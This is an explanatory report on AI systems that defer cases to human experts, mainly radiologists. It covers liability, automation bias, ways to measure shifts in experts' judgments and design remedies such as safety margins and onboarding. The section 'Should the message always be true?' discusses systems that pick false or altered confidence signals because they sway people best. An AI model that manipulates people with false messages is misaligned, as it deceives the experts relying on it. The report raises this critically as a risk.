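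Judges may plausibly follow an AI's recommendation to protect themselves from blame, but this is hard to test because a judge who simply finds the recommendation convincing would also follow it. Protection from blame should matter most when a decision is public and the possible mistake is easy to see, so it should matter little to a fraud analyst who approves a purchase that only her manager will check.

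### The law behind the incentive

In both the US and Germany, a malpractice case depends mostly on the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. On this basis, Price and colleagues concluded that doctors would face liability only if they departed from standard care and harmed the patient. By that reasoning, the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what a doctor would have done anyway. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues' prediction that courts would accept AI advice as a defence for unusual treatment well before they held doctors liable for rejecting it. The mock jurors sided against radiologists for overruling an AI flag, which suggests that liability for rejecting AI advice may follow soon after.

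The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. This gives a doctor clear authority to overrule the AI, but it may also weaken her excuse for following it. The requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as courts and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

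The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient injured by a defective AI can claim compensation from its manufacturer. Until now, he might have sued the doctor instead because a defect in an AI is hard to prove. The directive makes proving one easier, since courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect. This may somewhat reduce doctors' fear of being sued, but a doctor who expects the manufacturer to pay also has less reason to check the AI's output.

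US law can also penalise healthcare providers for following an algorithm. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) analyses a rule that holds them responsible when they rely on an algorithm that is less accurate for some patient groups and this contributes to a wrong decision. A doctor worried about this rule might overrule the AI more often for patients in those groups, even if her own judgment was no better than the AI's.

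### Do these fears change practice?

Doctors may worry about lawsuits without letting that worry affect a diagnosis. Tacconelli and colleagues accept that physicians don't mechanically adjust treatment to what a jury might think. A radiologist faces one claim every seven years, so she gets almost no feedback on how courts treat disagreements with AI, and her insurer usually pays if she loses.

Doctors also often overrule AI. In the German screening programme, radiologists rejected most of the AI's safety-net warnings, even though each rejection could be used against them in court if the woman had cancer. There was no comparison group of radiologists free from liability, so we don't know how many more warnings they would have rejected without that risk.

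The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were even harder to persuade. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). They had no real patients and so no lawsuits to fear, so the result is a poor test of liability. But it suggests that doctors' ordinary reluctance to change their minds could outweigh a modest legal incentive to follow the AI.

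Even so, liability can affect doctors who never think about juries. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that it can influence them through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' demands. For example, a hospital could require radiologists to give a reason whenever they reject a flag, as Kentucky did for judges who rejected its bail recommendation. Rejecting a flag would then take more effort for all of them.

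None of these experiments tested deferral, in which the AI leaves a scan to the radiologist without making a prediction. She then has no flag to contradict and no clearance to cite in her defense. Jurors might excuse her because the scan was hard even for the AI, or blame her because the handoff should have made her more careful.

A radiologist would also have more to fear from each study she read if an AI took over the easier half of her studies and those had never led to claims. She would then face one claim for every 50,000 studies she read instead of every 100,000. If she kept reading as many studies a year as before, she could expect a claim every three and a half years.

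The hospital that decides which cases the AI defers to doctors also has reason to fear blame. If the AI clears a scan that turns out to show cancer, the patient's lawyer will ask why no doctor looked at it. The hospital may therefore send doctors more cases than the error rates justify, so that a person has signed off on them.

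## How can the change in experts' judgments be measured?

To measure a performative shift, a hospital has to compare two answers to the same kind of case. One comes from a doctor working under the deployed policy and message, the other from a doctor working with no AI. With the doctors' error rates written as before, e_π(x) under policy π and e₀(x) without AI, the difference is

shift = average over deferred cases of [ e_π(x) − e₀(x) ]

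A positive shift means the doctors make more errors. The hospital should calculate the shift separately for ill and healthy patients, because a change in the doctors' criterion increases errors in one group and reduces them in the other, and these effects can cancel out in the total.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Comparing the doctors' error rates before and after launch is easiest, but the difference includes the effect of harder cases as well as any shift in the doctors' judgments. In the 1,000-scan example, doctors erred on 8.5% of scans when they read all of them. Under the broad policy, they read only the 400 medium and hard scans and erred on 17.6%. Without any AI, they would have erred on 13.75% of those 400. Harder cases therefore account for about 5.2 points of the 9.1-point rise, and the shift accounts for the other 3.9.

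Under the narrow policy, the comparison even makes an improvement look like a decline. The doctors' error rate doubles from 8.5% to 17%, although they have improved on the hard scans, which they used to get wrong 20% of the time.

The hospital can remove most of this distortion by running the model on its old scans and looking only at those the model would have deferred. Other changes between the two periods, such as new staff, a new scanner or a bad flu season, can still affect the comparison.

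### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores live cases but the clinicians never see its output. The hospital learns which cases the policy would defer and how often doctors err on them without AI, which gives an up-to-date e₀(x) for those cases. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service, counts the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage. This does make the trial safer, but because the doctors have nothing to react to, the trial can't measure e_π(x) and so can't show how their judgments would change.

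Silent running also keeps a hospital from blaming doctors for errors they made by following a faulty model. *The silent trial* describes a model that looked for obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

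The main drawbacks of a silent trial are delay and paperwork. In the British trial, local governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation because nothing changed for patients. In American hospitals, the ethics review should be quick, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the ethics board must also decide whether the software is a medical device. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that no formal guidance exists and that terms and reporting vary widely, so silent trials at different hospitals may be hard to compare.

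### Reading the same cases twice

In a paired reader study, the same doctors judge the same cases with and without AI. Differences between doctors and between cases then have little effect on the comparison, so the study needs fewer doctors and cases. However, it takes up experts' time and requires a gap of several weeks between readings so that the doctors forget the images.

When experts judge cases both with and without AI, an effect of the order can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. This may have happened in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, where all the clinicians started without AI. Having half of the experts start with AI solves this problem, unless working with the AI changes how they later judge cases without it.

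A bigger problem is that doctors may read images differently in a study than at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists judge the same 100 mammograms in both settings. Half showed cancer. When the mammograms were mixed into routine screening, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a laboratory session nine months after the clinical phase ended, six of the radiologists missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

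Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the rarity of cancer in routine work. The two settings differed in other ways too, but they argue that readers' motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. The rates imply that c fell from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory, while d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. The rise in d′ could also be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers.

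A reader study could still measure the shift correctly if the laboratory setting affected experts' judgments equally in both rounds. That seems unlikely for deferral, because a doctor's reaction to a deferred case depends on what she believes about the rest of her queue. Reproducing a realistic queue would require paying experts to read thousands of normal scans.

### Planting known cases

The clinical half of that experiment can serve as a measurement method by itself. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues inserted the 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They gave the cases invented names and record numbers, and included earlier mammograms for 46% of them. A radiologist found out that a case was planted only if she tried to file a final abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

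A hospital could plant matched sets of cases before and after the AI's launch, or the same set at sites with and without AI. It already knows the diagnoses, so it doesn't have to wait years for missed cancers to appear. It can also plant cases that the AI would normally decide. But as the retraining example showed, doctors may judge those cases differently once the policy routinely defers them to doctors.

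If deferred cases normally arrive with a message, planted cases need one too, so the hospital should run them through the AI first. Otherwise, doctors will see messages that don't fit the images. Planting too many cases can also change the behaviour that the hospital wants to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found in laboratory experiments that planted cases, or catch trials, shifted the criterion compared with ordinary double screening, but found no convincing evidence that they improved d′.

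Planted cases also involve deception. Evans and colleagues obtained approval from the hospital's ethics board and written consent from all 14 radiologists, who agreed to take part without knowing which cases were fictitious. The researchers kept these cases out of the official reports. Each radiologist read only about eight of them, which took little time from real patients but was too few to assess any one radiologist's performance. The method suits work done from images or files, but researchers can't use it where experts see patients in person, such as when treating sepsis on a ward.

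### Randomising cases and messages

A hospital could send doctors a random sample of the cases that the AI would normally decide. This would show how often doctors err on those cases while the AI is in use, which ordinary records can't show. It wouldn't by itself measure how much the AI has changed their judgments, because all of the doctors know about the AI and there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

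*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) calls random deferral "impractical/unethical". That is a good objection to letting the AI decide a random share of the cases it is bad at, but a weaker one to sending a doctor extra cases, which mostly takes up her time. Randomising in both directions is also easier to defend near the cutoff, where the developer expects the doctor and the AI to do about equally well.

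Too many extra cases would change what doctors should infer from a deferral. In the earlier screening example, 6.3% of the 3,000 deferred patients are ill. Adding 300 of the 7,000 cleared scans lowers that share to 5.8%, which doctors might not notice. Adding 3,000 lowers it to 3.2%, and a sensible doctor would become stricter.

Varying the message takes less work because only the text on the screen changes. Bondi and colleagues randomly assigned wildlife photographs to four messages, so differences in judgments between the messages can't come from the photographs. This design measures the effect of each message under one policy, but not how judgments change from unassisted work.

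Hiding an AI's prediction from a doctor leaves the patient with ordinary care, which is acceptable while nobody knows whether the prediction helps. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, showing the prediction reduced accuracy. Withholding a prediction is harder to justify once there is good evidence that it helps, or when it is a warning that a patient may die within hours. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make them stop the trial early.

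### When one case affects the next

A trial that shows the AI's output on some cases and hides it on others can give a wrong estimate of the AI's effect, because people carry habits from one case to the next. This may have happened in the Dane County trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

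*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models a judge who becomes more willing to follow a score the more often she sees one. Suppose that when she disagrees with a score, she follows it 40% of the time if she sees scores in half of her cases, and 60% if she sees them in all of her cases. A trial that shows her scores in a random half of her cases would measure 40%, but full deployment would produce 60%. If frequent high-risk warnings instead make her less responsive, the trial would overestimate the effect.

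A test for such carry-over in the randomised trial in Dane County found none. But the test was for effects of case order. The judge saw the score in about half of the cases whatever the order, so the test couldn't detect a reaction to that overall share.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the error can become. Suppose long use of an AI that is right 80% of the time makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy on yes-or-no decisions then rises by 12 points. In a long trial that shows the AI's output on a random half of cases, only about 6 of those points appear.

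### Introducing the AI at different times

Researchers can also randomise people or sites instead of cases, and give them the AI at different times. On any given date, some doctors have no AI, some have just received it and others have used it for months. Suppose these groups' accuracy on similar cases is 86%, 90% and 84%, respectively. The AI then raises accuracy by 4 points at first, but habituation lowers it by 6, for an overall loss of 2. A trial that compared only doctors who always had AI with doctors who never had it would detect the loss but not the initial gain.

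Wang and Baiocchi add groups that start with the AI and lose it at random dates. These groups show whether past use of the AI changes how doctors judge cases without it. If it does, doctors who have used the AI are a poor baseline for unassisted judgment. Taking the AI away is harder to defend than making a site wait for it, because the doctors may have come to depend on it.

Staggered introduction works best for studying deferral when the model also runs silently at the sites still waiting to adopt it. Doctors at those sites read every case unassisted, while the model records which cases it would have deferred. Doctors at sites already using the model read only the cases it defers. Comparing error rates on the deferred cases with those on the cases that would have been deferred directly measures the change in doctors' judgments, provided that patients at both sets of sites are similar and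 get the same follow-up tests.

This design needs many experts. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it took at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the carry-over was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Doctors in the same department also influence each other, so researchers may have to randomise whole hospitals. The design also relies on the AI staying the same throughout, but the AI changed during the German mammography study.

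### Comparing human and model answers

Palomba and colleagues propose evaluating a deferral system by using its records to estimate how much accuracy changes because a person, rather than the model, decides a case. What the method can estimate depends on which answers were recorded.

In the easier situation, the developer has the model's answer to every case, including those it deferred. She can then compare the human and the model on each deferred case:

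effect of deferral = share of deferred cases the human got right − share the model would have got right

The gain in accuracy on deferred cases differs from the usual measure, which is the gain over all cases. If the system defers 10% of cases to people and overall accuracy rises by 2 points, people are 20 points more accurate than the model on those cases.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. On chest X-rays with about a fifth of the cases deferred, human readers were about 21 points more accurate than the model. The difference was 26 points for male patients, but for female patients it was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

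When a developer has only the model's answers to the cases it kept and the human answers to the cases it deferred, no case has both. She can instead compare cases just on either side of the deferral cutoff, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If the model is right on 84% of the cases it barely kept and doctors are right on 88% of those it barely deferred, deferral raises accuracy by 4 percentage points at the cutoff. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on cases far from the cutoff.

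This comparison can still show which way to move the cutoff. In the synthetic data, people were 36 points less accurate than the model at the cutoff when the model kept only 20% of cases, so it should have kept more. They were 49 points more accurate when it kept 60%, so it should have kept fewer. On the real data, most estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because few cases were near the cutoff.

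The cutoff method requires human accuracy to change smoothly at the cutoff. Palomba and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if experts put extra effort into deferred cases. The difference at the cutoff would then combine the effect of replacing the model with a person and the effect of telling that person that the AI deferred. The suggested checks would not detect this problem, because they test for jumps in the number of cases or in patients' characteristics, and a doctor's extra effort would not change either.

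Even with all of the model's answers, the framework compares doctors with the model, not with how they would do unassisted. Under the broad policy in the 1,000-scan example, the AI would have erred on 18.75% of the deferred scans and the doctors erred on 17.6%, so deferral appears to reduce the error rate by 1.1 points. With unassisted doctors, the reduction would have been 5 points. The framework measures the 1.1-point gain correctly, but it can't show that the doctors' reaction removed the rest of the 5 points or predict how they would react to another cutoff. Palomba and colleagues leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

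A group of hospitals could measure part of the influence that an AI's selection of cases has on doctors' judgments by using two different cutoffs for which cases the AI sends to doctors. Doctors at every hospital would receive the hardest cases, so if those under one cutoff made more errors on these cases, that would suggest they were reacting to the other cases in their queue. The hospitals would have to be assigned to the cutoffs at random, because otherwise the difference might reflect better doctors at some hospitals.

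### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether doctors miss 15% of ill patients under deferral instead of 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a change that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of ill patients it needs in each arm, with and without deferral, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 ] / 0.05² ≈ 680

If 6.3% of deferred patients are ill, each arm needs about 10,800 deferred cases. In the screening example, screening 10,000 people produces about 3,000 deferred cases, 190 of them ill. A hospital that screens 10,000 people a year would need about three and a half years to fill one arm and seven to fill both, and it would probably have replaced the AI by then.

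The true requirement is larger because some readers miss more than others, so 100 cases from one reader tell the hospital less than 100 cases from 100 readers. The standard correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of ill patients per reader and ρ measures how similar one reader's results are to each other. With 20 different readers in each arm and a ρ of just 0.02, the requirement rises to about 2,080 ill patients, or 33,000 deferred cases, per arm. With 13 readers or fewer, no number of cases would be enough. Having the same readers in both arms reduces the problem, because their stable differences cancel out.

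A small hospital can't measure a modest rise in missed cancers on its own. If it planted 50 known cancers in each arm, it could reliably detect only a rise in the miss rate from 10% to about 32% or more. It would do better to pool its data with other hospitals that use the same policy and message.

The hospital can measure false alarms much sooner. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 healthy patients per arm before correcting for readers, and the hospital's doctors see that many deferred cases in three months. More false alarms would be an early sign that doctors had lowered their criterion, though the hospital couldn't tell from them alone whether doctors were also finding more disease.

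### What to log

Routine records can reveal a change long before there are enough missed cases to count:

| What to log | What a change may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | More or less effort | Harder cases or slower software |
| Share of cases called positive | A moved criterion | More ill patients in the queue |
| Agreement with the AI | More or less reliance | A more accurate AI |
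| Overrides, and who turned out to be right | Better or worse use of the AI | A new rule that doctors must explain overrides |
| Message shown | A reaction to its wording | A change of policy at the same time |

The hospital should also record the policy version, the reader and the model's score for each case, so that it can compare cases of similar difficulty. It needs to record the AI's answer even when the doctor doesn't see it. If a doctor agrees with the AI 85% of the time when its answer is hidden and 90% of the time when it is visible, seeing the answer has raised agreement by at most five points. Without the 85% figure, the hospital could wrongly conclude that the doctor almost always follows the AI.

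The hospital has to start logging during the silent trial, because after launch it can't measure how long doctors used to spend on the cases that the AI now sends them.

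## How can a deferral system be designed for experts who react to it?

A hospital has to choose its first deferral policy before it can measure how its doctors react to it. The simplest design method requires only an upper limit on how much worse the doctors' judgments might get. Other methods could achieve more, but they require records of how doctors behave while using the system.

### Leaving a safety margin

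With a safety margin, the hospital defers a case only if

a(x) − e₀(x) > m

where a(x) is the AI's chance of error, e₀(x) is the doctors' chance of error without AI, and m is the largest plausible worsening in the doctors' judgment.

In the 1,000-scan example, unassisted doctors beat the AI by 2 percentage points on medium scans and by 10 on hard ones. With a margin of 5 points, the AI therefore keeps the medium scans and doctors read the hard ones. Even if the doctors' error rate then rose by 5 points, the team would err on 7.95% of scans, compared with 8.7% for the AI alone and 8.5% for the doctors alone. The margin also prevents the retraining cycle, because e₀(x) comes from before launch and doesn't change when the policy does.

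The margin m works like γ, the penalty for an expert's time in the learning-to-defer loss, so a developer can add it to existing software just by raising γ by m. She should leave the margin out when she reports the system's performance, since it isn't a real loss.

Choosing the margin m is harder. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were 7 points less accurate when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI, though that could be chance. Skewed queues of galaxy pictures lowered accuracy by about 10 points. With a 10-point margin, the hospital would defer no scans to its doctors, which would be slightly worse than having them read every scan without the AI. A wide margin therefore protects only against the doctors' errors, because it gives more cases to the AI.

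Doctors could worsen even more if they see the AI's prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In the example, the AI is wrong on 30% of the hard scans. If the doctors' accuracy on those scans fell by 37 points, as it did for the very experienced readers, their error rate across all hard scans would rise by about 11 points. That is more than their whole advantage, although correct predictions would make up for some of it. A hospital that relies on a margin should probably hide the AI's predictions on deferred cases.

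A margin can also lead to more errors if the doctors would have improved under the broad policy. Suppose they would have concentrated harder and erred on only 6% of medium scans and 17% of hard ones. The team would then have made 52.5 errors per 1,000 scans, but with the margin it makes 67.5. The hospital never learns that the broad policy would have been better, because no medium scans reach the doctors.

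*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found improvement of this kind with a tool that checks clinicians' work during a visit and gives a red rating when it finds a problem. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. The clinicians with the tool were therefore making fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. But the AI gave the ratings, so some of them may just have learned what it rates well. The tool also advises on cases instead of deferring them.

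### Training on decisions made with the AI in use

After launch, the developer can replace e₀(x) with a model trained on decisions that doctors made while the system was running. This model takes both the scan and the message as inputs. It might predict, for example, that doctors err on 18% of a certain kind of scan when they see the AI's prediction and on 14% when they don't.

The model can learn how a message affects doctors' accuracy only if doctors saw similar scans with different messages. Suppose the software shows its prediction only when its confidence is above 80%. Scans with a prediction are then easier than scans without one, so the model will overestimate how much showing the prediction improves doctors' accuracy. Randomising the message for each scan solves this problem.

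The model also needs some description of the policy, such as the share of scans that doctors receive. In the 1,000-scan example, a developer who had tried both policies and kept the results separate would know that the narrow one leads to fewer errors and would have no reason to keep switching. But most hospitals will have data from only one policy, so they would need to pool their records with those of hospitals that use other cutoffs.

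The biggest gap in the data is the cases that the AI never defers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick point out that a system that rarely defers to an expert can't detect when she recovers from a bad period, and suggest occasionally deferring cases just to gather feedback. Collecting enough feedback this way can be slow. If the hospital uses the narrow policy and sends doctors a random 2% of medium scans, it gets five readings of medium scans per 1,000 scans and needs 100,000 scans to collect 500. As with the blind audit, those readings may not show how doctors would judge medium scans under the broad policy.

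A short trial of the broad policy would give more relevant data, which the hospital could use to replace the guessed margin with a measured one. It could defer medium scans once it was reasonably sure that the doctors' error rate was below the AI's 12%. If doctors in the trial got 8% of 100 medium scans wrong, the 95% confidence interval would reach 13%, so the scans should stay with the AI for now. If they got 8% of 500 wrong, the interval would reach only 10%, and the hospital could start deferring medium scans.

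Data from deployment also go out of date. By the second year, the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected the AI's positive findings much less often, so a model trained on their early decisions would have greatly overestimated how often they later disagreed with the AI.

### Choosing the message together with the policy

A developer who can predict how doctors respond to each message can choose the best message for each case. Gao and colleagues designed a system that does this at the same time as it decides whether to defer. It handles each case in four steps:

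1. The AI makes a prediction.
2. A deferral rule either accepts that prediction as final or consults a person.
3. If the system consults a person, a signal rule chooses what she sees, such as the AI's confidence or a warning that the AI may be unreliable.
4. She gives her answer, and a combining rule merges it with the AI's prediction.

Each combination of a deferral decision, a signal and a combining rule is an action. The system compares actions using an outcome model. For a given case and action, the model estimates how likely each final answer is and how likely that answer is to be right.

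The outcome model learns from records of past interactions. It first treats every outcome as equally likely. An audit then searches for a policy whose average loss in the records differs from the model's prediction, and training adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Training stops when the audit finds no difference above a set tolerance. The model has to be about right on the average losses of the policies under consideration, but it doesn't have to predict each person's answers exactly.

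The penalty for consulting a person is added after training, so it can be changed without retraining the system. Suppose the model predicts an error rate of 20% on a case if the AI decides, 15% if a doctor decides after seeing the AI's prediction, and 12% if she decides without seeing it. If the penalty for using her time is 5 points of error, the system should consult her without showing the prediction, for a total of 17 points. If the clinic gets busy and the penalty rises to 10 points, that total becomes 22, which is above the AI's 20, so the AI should decide.

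The theory assumes that every action had at least some minimum chance of being taken in every kind of case in the records. The method needs more records when that minimum is smaller, and according to the paper's bounds, lowering it from 10% to 1% multiplies the number needed by between 10 and 100. If a fraud system approves every purchase below a fixed score, those purchases have no chance of human review, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

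### How well did it work?

Gao and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, and never put a learned policy in front of real people.

The first used tasks on art and sarcasm from an earlier dataset of more than 30,000 interactions. The researchers fitted a simulator of human behaviour to the data, then trained and tested their system only on simulated answers. On the sarcasm task, with no penalty for consulting people, the better of two versions was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the best single policy for all cases and 72.2% for always asking people with the AI's advice unchanged. On the art task, the system did about as well as the AI alone. People had already given a first answer in every case, so the system decided only whether to ask them again.

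The second experiment used real answers from 159 radiologists, which Agarwal and colleagues collected in their study of chest X-rays. The system chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction. Its score was 1 minus the average gap between the reported probability of disease and the truth. With no penalty for consulting a radiologist, it scored 0.795 for airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs), compared with 0.771 for always using a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction.

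For the other condition, an abnormality around the heart, it scored 0.768 and the comparison policy scored 0.743. But the AI alone also scored 0.768 on that condition, so consulting radiologists on more than three-quarters of these cases did not improve the score. The comparison policy did worse only because it had to use the same action for both conditions. The test included only 65 X-rays, so even the gain for airspace opacity is uncertain.

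The third experiment, on predicting house prices, again used simulated human revisions. The system reduced the average error from 13.4% to 10.5%, but it asked for a revision in fewer than 3% of cases. When the penalty for revisions was so high that it never asked for one, the error was still 10.6%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from choosing well among three existing estimates, one human and two from AI, and hardly any from predicting how people react to advice.

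In the radiologist experiment, the system consulted radiologists less often as the penalty for using their time increased. For airspace opacity, it consulted them on 94% of cases with no penalty, 54% with a penalty of 0.02 points of score and 8% with a penalty of 0.05. But this adjustment assumes that a radiologist judges cases the same way whether she receives 8% of them or 94%. If she doesn't, the system needs new data when the penalty changes.

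### Should the message always be true?

A system that picks messages by their effect may choose a false one because it works best. In the simulated experiment, the signals included altered versions of the AI's confidence. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, object that this technique "deliberately misleads" people about the AI's ability. Gao and colleagues also warn that their own framework could manipulate people's judgments.

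A false message may also stop working over time. A radiologist who works with an AI for months may notice that it is right less often than its displayed confidence implies. She would then start to discount that confidence, and the records that made the false message look effective would no longer reflect how she responds. It seems safer to let the system choose only among true messages, such as showing the AI's prediction or showing only that the AI deferred.

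A developer should also keep the list of possible advice policies short. Bordt and von Luxburg studied a machine that learns how best to advise a person who has information the machine lacks. They proved that, in the worst case, the average loss per case during learning is at least proportional to √(N/T), where N is the number of policies the machine considers and T is the number of cases. A developer who considers nine times as many policies may therefore need nine times as many cases to keep the average loss equally low.

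### Adapting to each expert

Radiologists differ greatly in how often they accept an AI's findings, so the best message for one may be wrong for another. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns which kind of support each user needs. It starts with no information about the user. For each new case, it estimates how often the user errs on similar cases with each kind of support. It then chooses the kind with the lowest estimate, while giving some preference to kinds it has rarely tried. After the user answers, it checks the answer and updates its estimates.

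The researchers tested Modiste on 80 people recruited online. In one task, 30 of them identified animals in 100 pictures with either no help, a model's prediction or other people's answers. The researchers had degraded some of the pictures so that each kind of support was good for some animals and bad for others. People made significantly fewer errors with the better version of Modiste than with any alternative. However, the researchers had designed the task to suit personalisation, and only five people tried each alternative.

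In the other task, 50 people answered 60 questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics, with or without an answer from a language model. Participants with Modiste did better than those who never saw the model's answers, but no better than those who always saw them. Most people did better with the model's help, so there was little to gain from personalising when they saw its answers.

Modiste needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. That is possible in a quiz but not in breast screening, where a missed cancer can take two or three years to discover. Bhatt and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. A hospital could train the tool on planted cases with known diagnoses, though it would need many to cover every radiologist.

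The method of Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick also tracks individual experts, but it adjusts who decides instead of what the expert sees. It learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and also uses whether her last observed answer was right. On a picture-sorting task with simulated experts, it beat ordinary learning to defer by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Most of this came from learning the usual pattern, since withholding all feedback on the expert's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. The method doesn't model performative shifts, which would depart from the usual pattern, so it would have to rely on the feedback to detect them. When one simulated expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points, the feedback improved performance by 0.58 points.

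### Teaching experts about the AI

The remedies so far work around the experts' reaction without trying to change it. A hospital can also try to improve that reaction by teaching doctors what the AI is good and bad at.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes an experiment in which 150 online workers answered questions about short passages of text. For each question, they could write an answer or let an AI answer for them. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 first worked through nine chosen examples, saw whether the AI had been right, and wrote down a lesson from each, such as that the AI is good at questions about musicians.

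The taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how well their answers matched the correct ones. A group without teaching scored 57.6, but they had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Only half of the taught workers drew the right lessons. They scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. Teaching may not explain all of this large difference, because careful workers may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

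In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues automated the choice of lessons. They first recorded how well 25 people spotted traffic lights in blurred photographs, both with and without an AI's help. An algorithm then looked for groups of photographs on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words, such as "clear highways at night". New participants practised on an example from each group and learned whether to trust the AI on that group.

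Participants who had this onboarding were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the AI without it. People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time, so combining the two without onboarding did not improve accuracy. Participants who had the onboarding also took about 6 seconds per photograph instead of 8. Those given a simpler onboarding were right 80.4% of the time, too close to 82.6% to show that the new algorithm chose better lessons.

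The same onboarding had no effect when people answered general-knowledge questions with help from GPT-3.5 (they were right 74.4% of the time with onboarding and 75.0% without). Live recommendations on when to trust the AI didn't reliably help in either task. On the general-knowledge questions, people who got the recommendations without onboarding were right 69.8% of the time and took 6 seconds longer per question, although the fall in accuracy could be due to chance.

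All of this teaching was about when to accept an AI's advice. Doctors who receive deferred cases need to know other things, especially how many cases the AI clears, why it passes on the rest and how common disease is among the cases it passes on. The fact-checking experiment offers some evidence that such facts help. Participants who knew only the average share of true statements among those passed on to them did almost exactly as well as the researchers had forecast.

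A hospital should train its doctors before it collects the data for its deferral model, because later training may change their judgments and make the model out of date.

### Tests on working professionals

The onboarding studies used members of the public, and physicians may be harder to influence. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested an intervention meant to match physicians' trust to an AI's accuracy. The physicians read patients' histories and the AI's lists of possible diagnoses. Those who had the intervention were no more accurate than those who didn't, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The researchers suggest the method may be to blame, because nothing warned the physicians when they were trusting the AI too much. In the photograph study, by contrast, participants found out after each practice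 example whether the AI had been right.

Sweden's MASAI trial is the best test on professionals of choosing the message and the policy together, because its designers chose both how many radiologists would read each exam and what they would see. The results were good, but the designers relied on their own judgment about how radiologists would react, not on a model trained on radiologists' decisions. The trial also didn't test deferral, because every exam was still read by at least one radiologist.

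None of these studies tried a safety margin on working professionals, although it would be the easiest remedy to test. A group of hospitals could randomly assign half its sites to a cutoff with a margin and half to one without. Cases between the two cutoffs would go to the AI at some sites and to doctors at the others. If the doctors made more errors on these cases than the AI did, the margin would be worthwhile.
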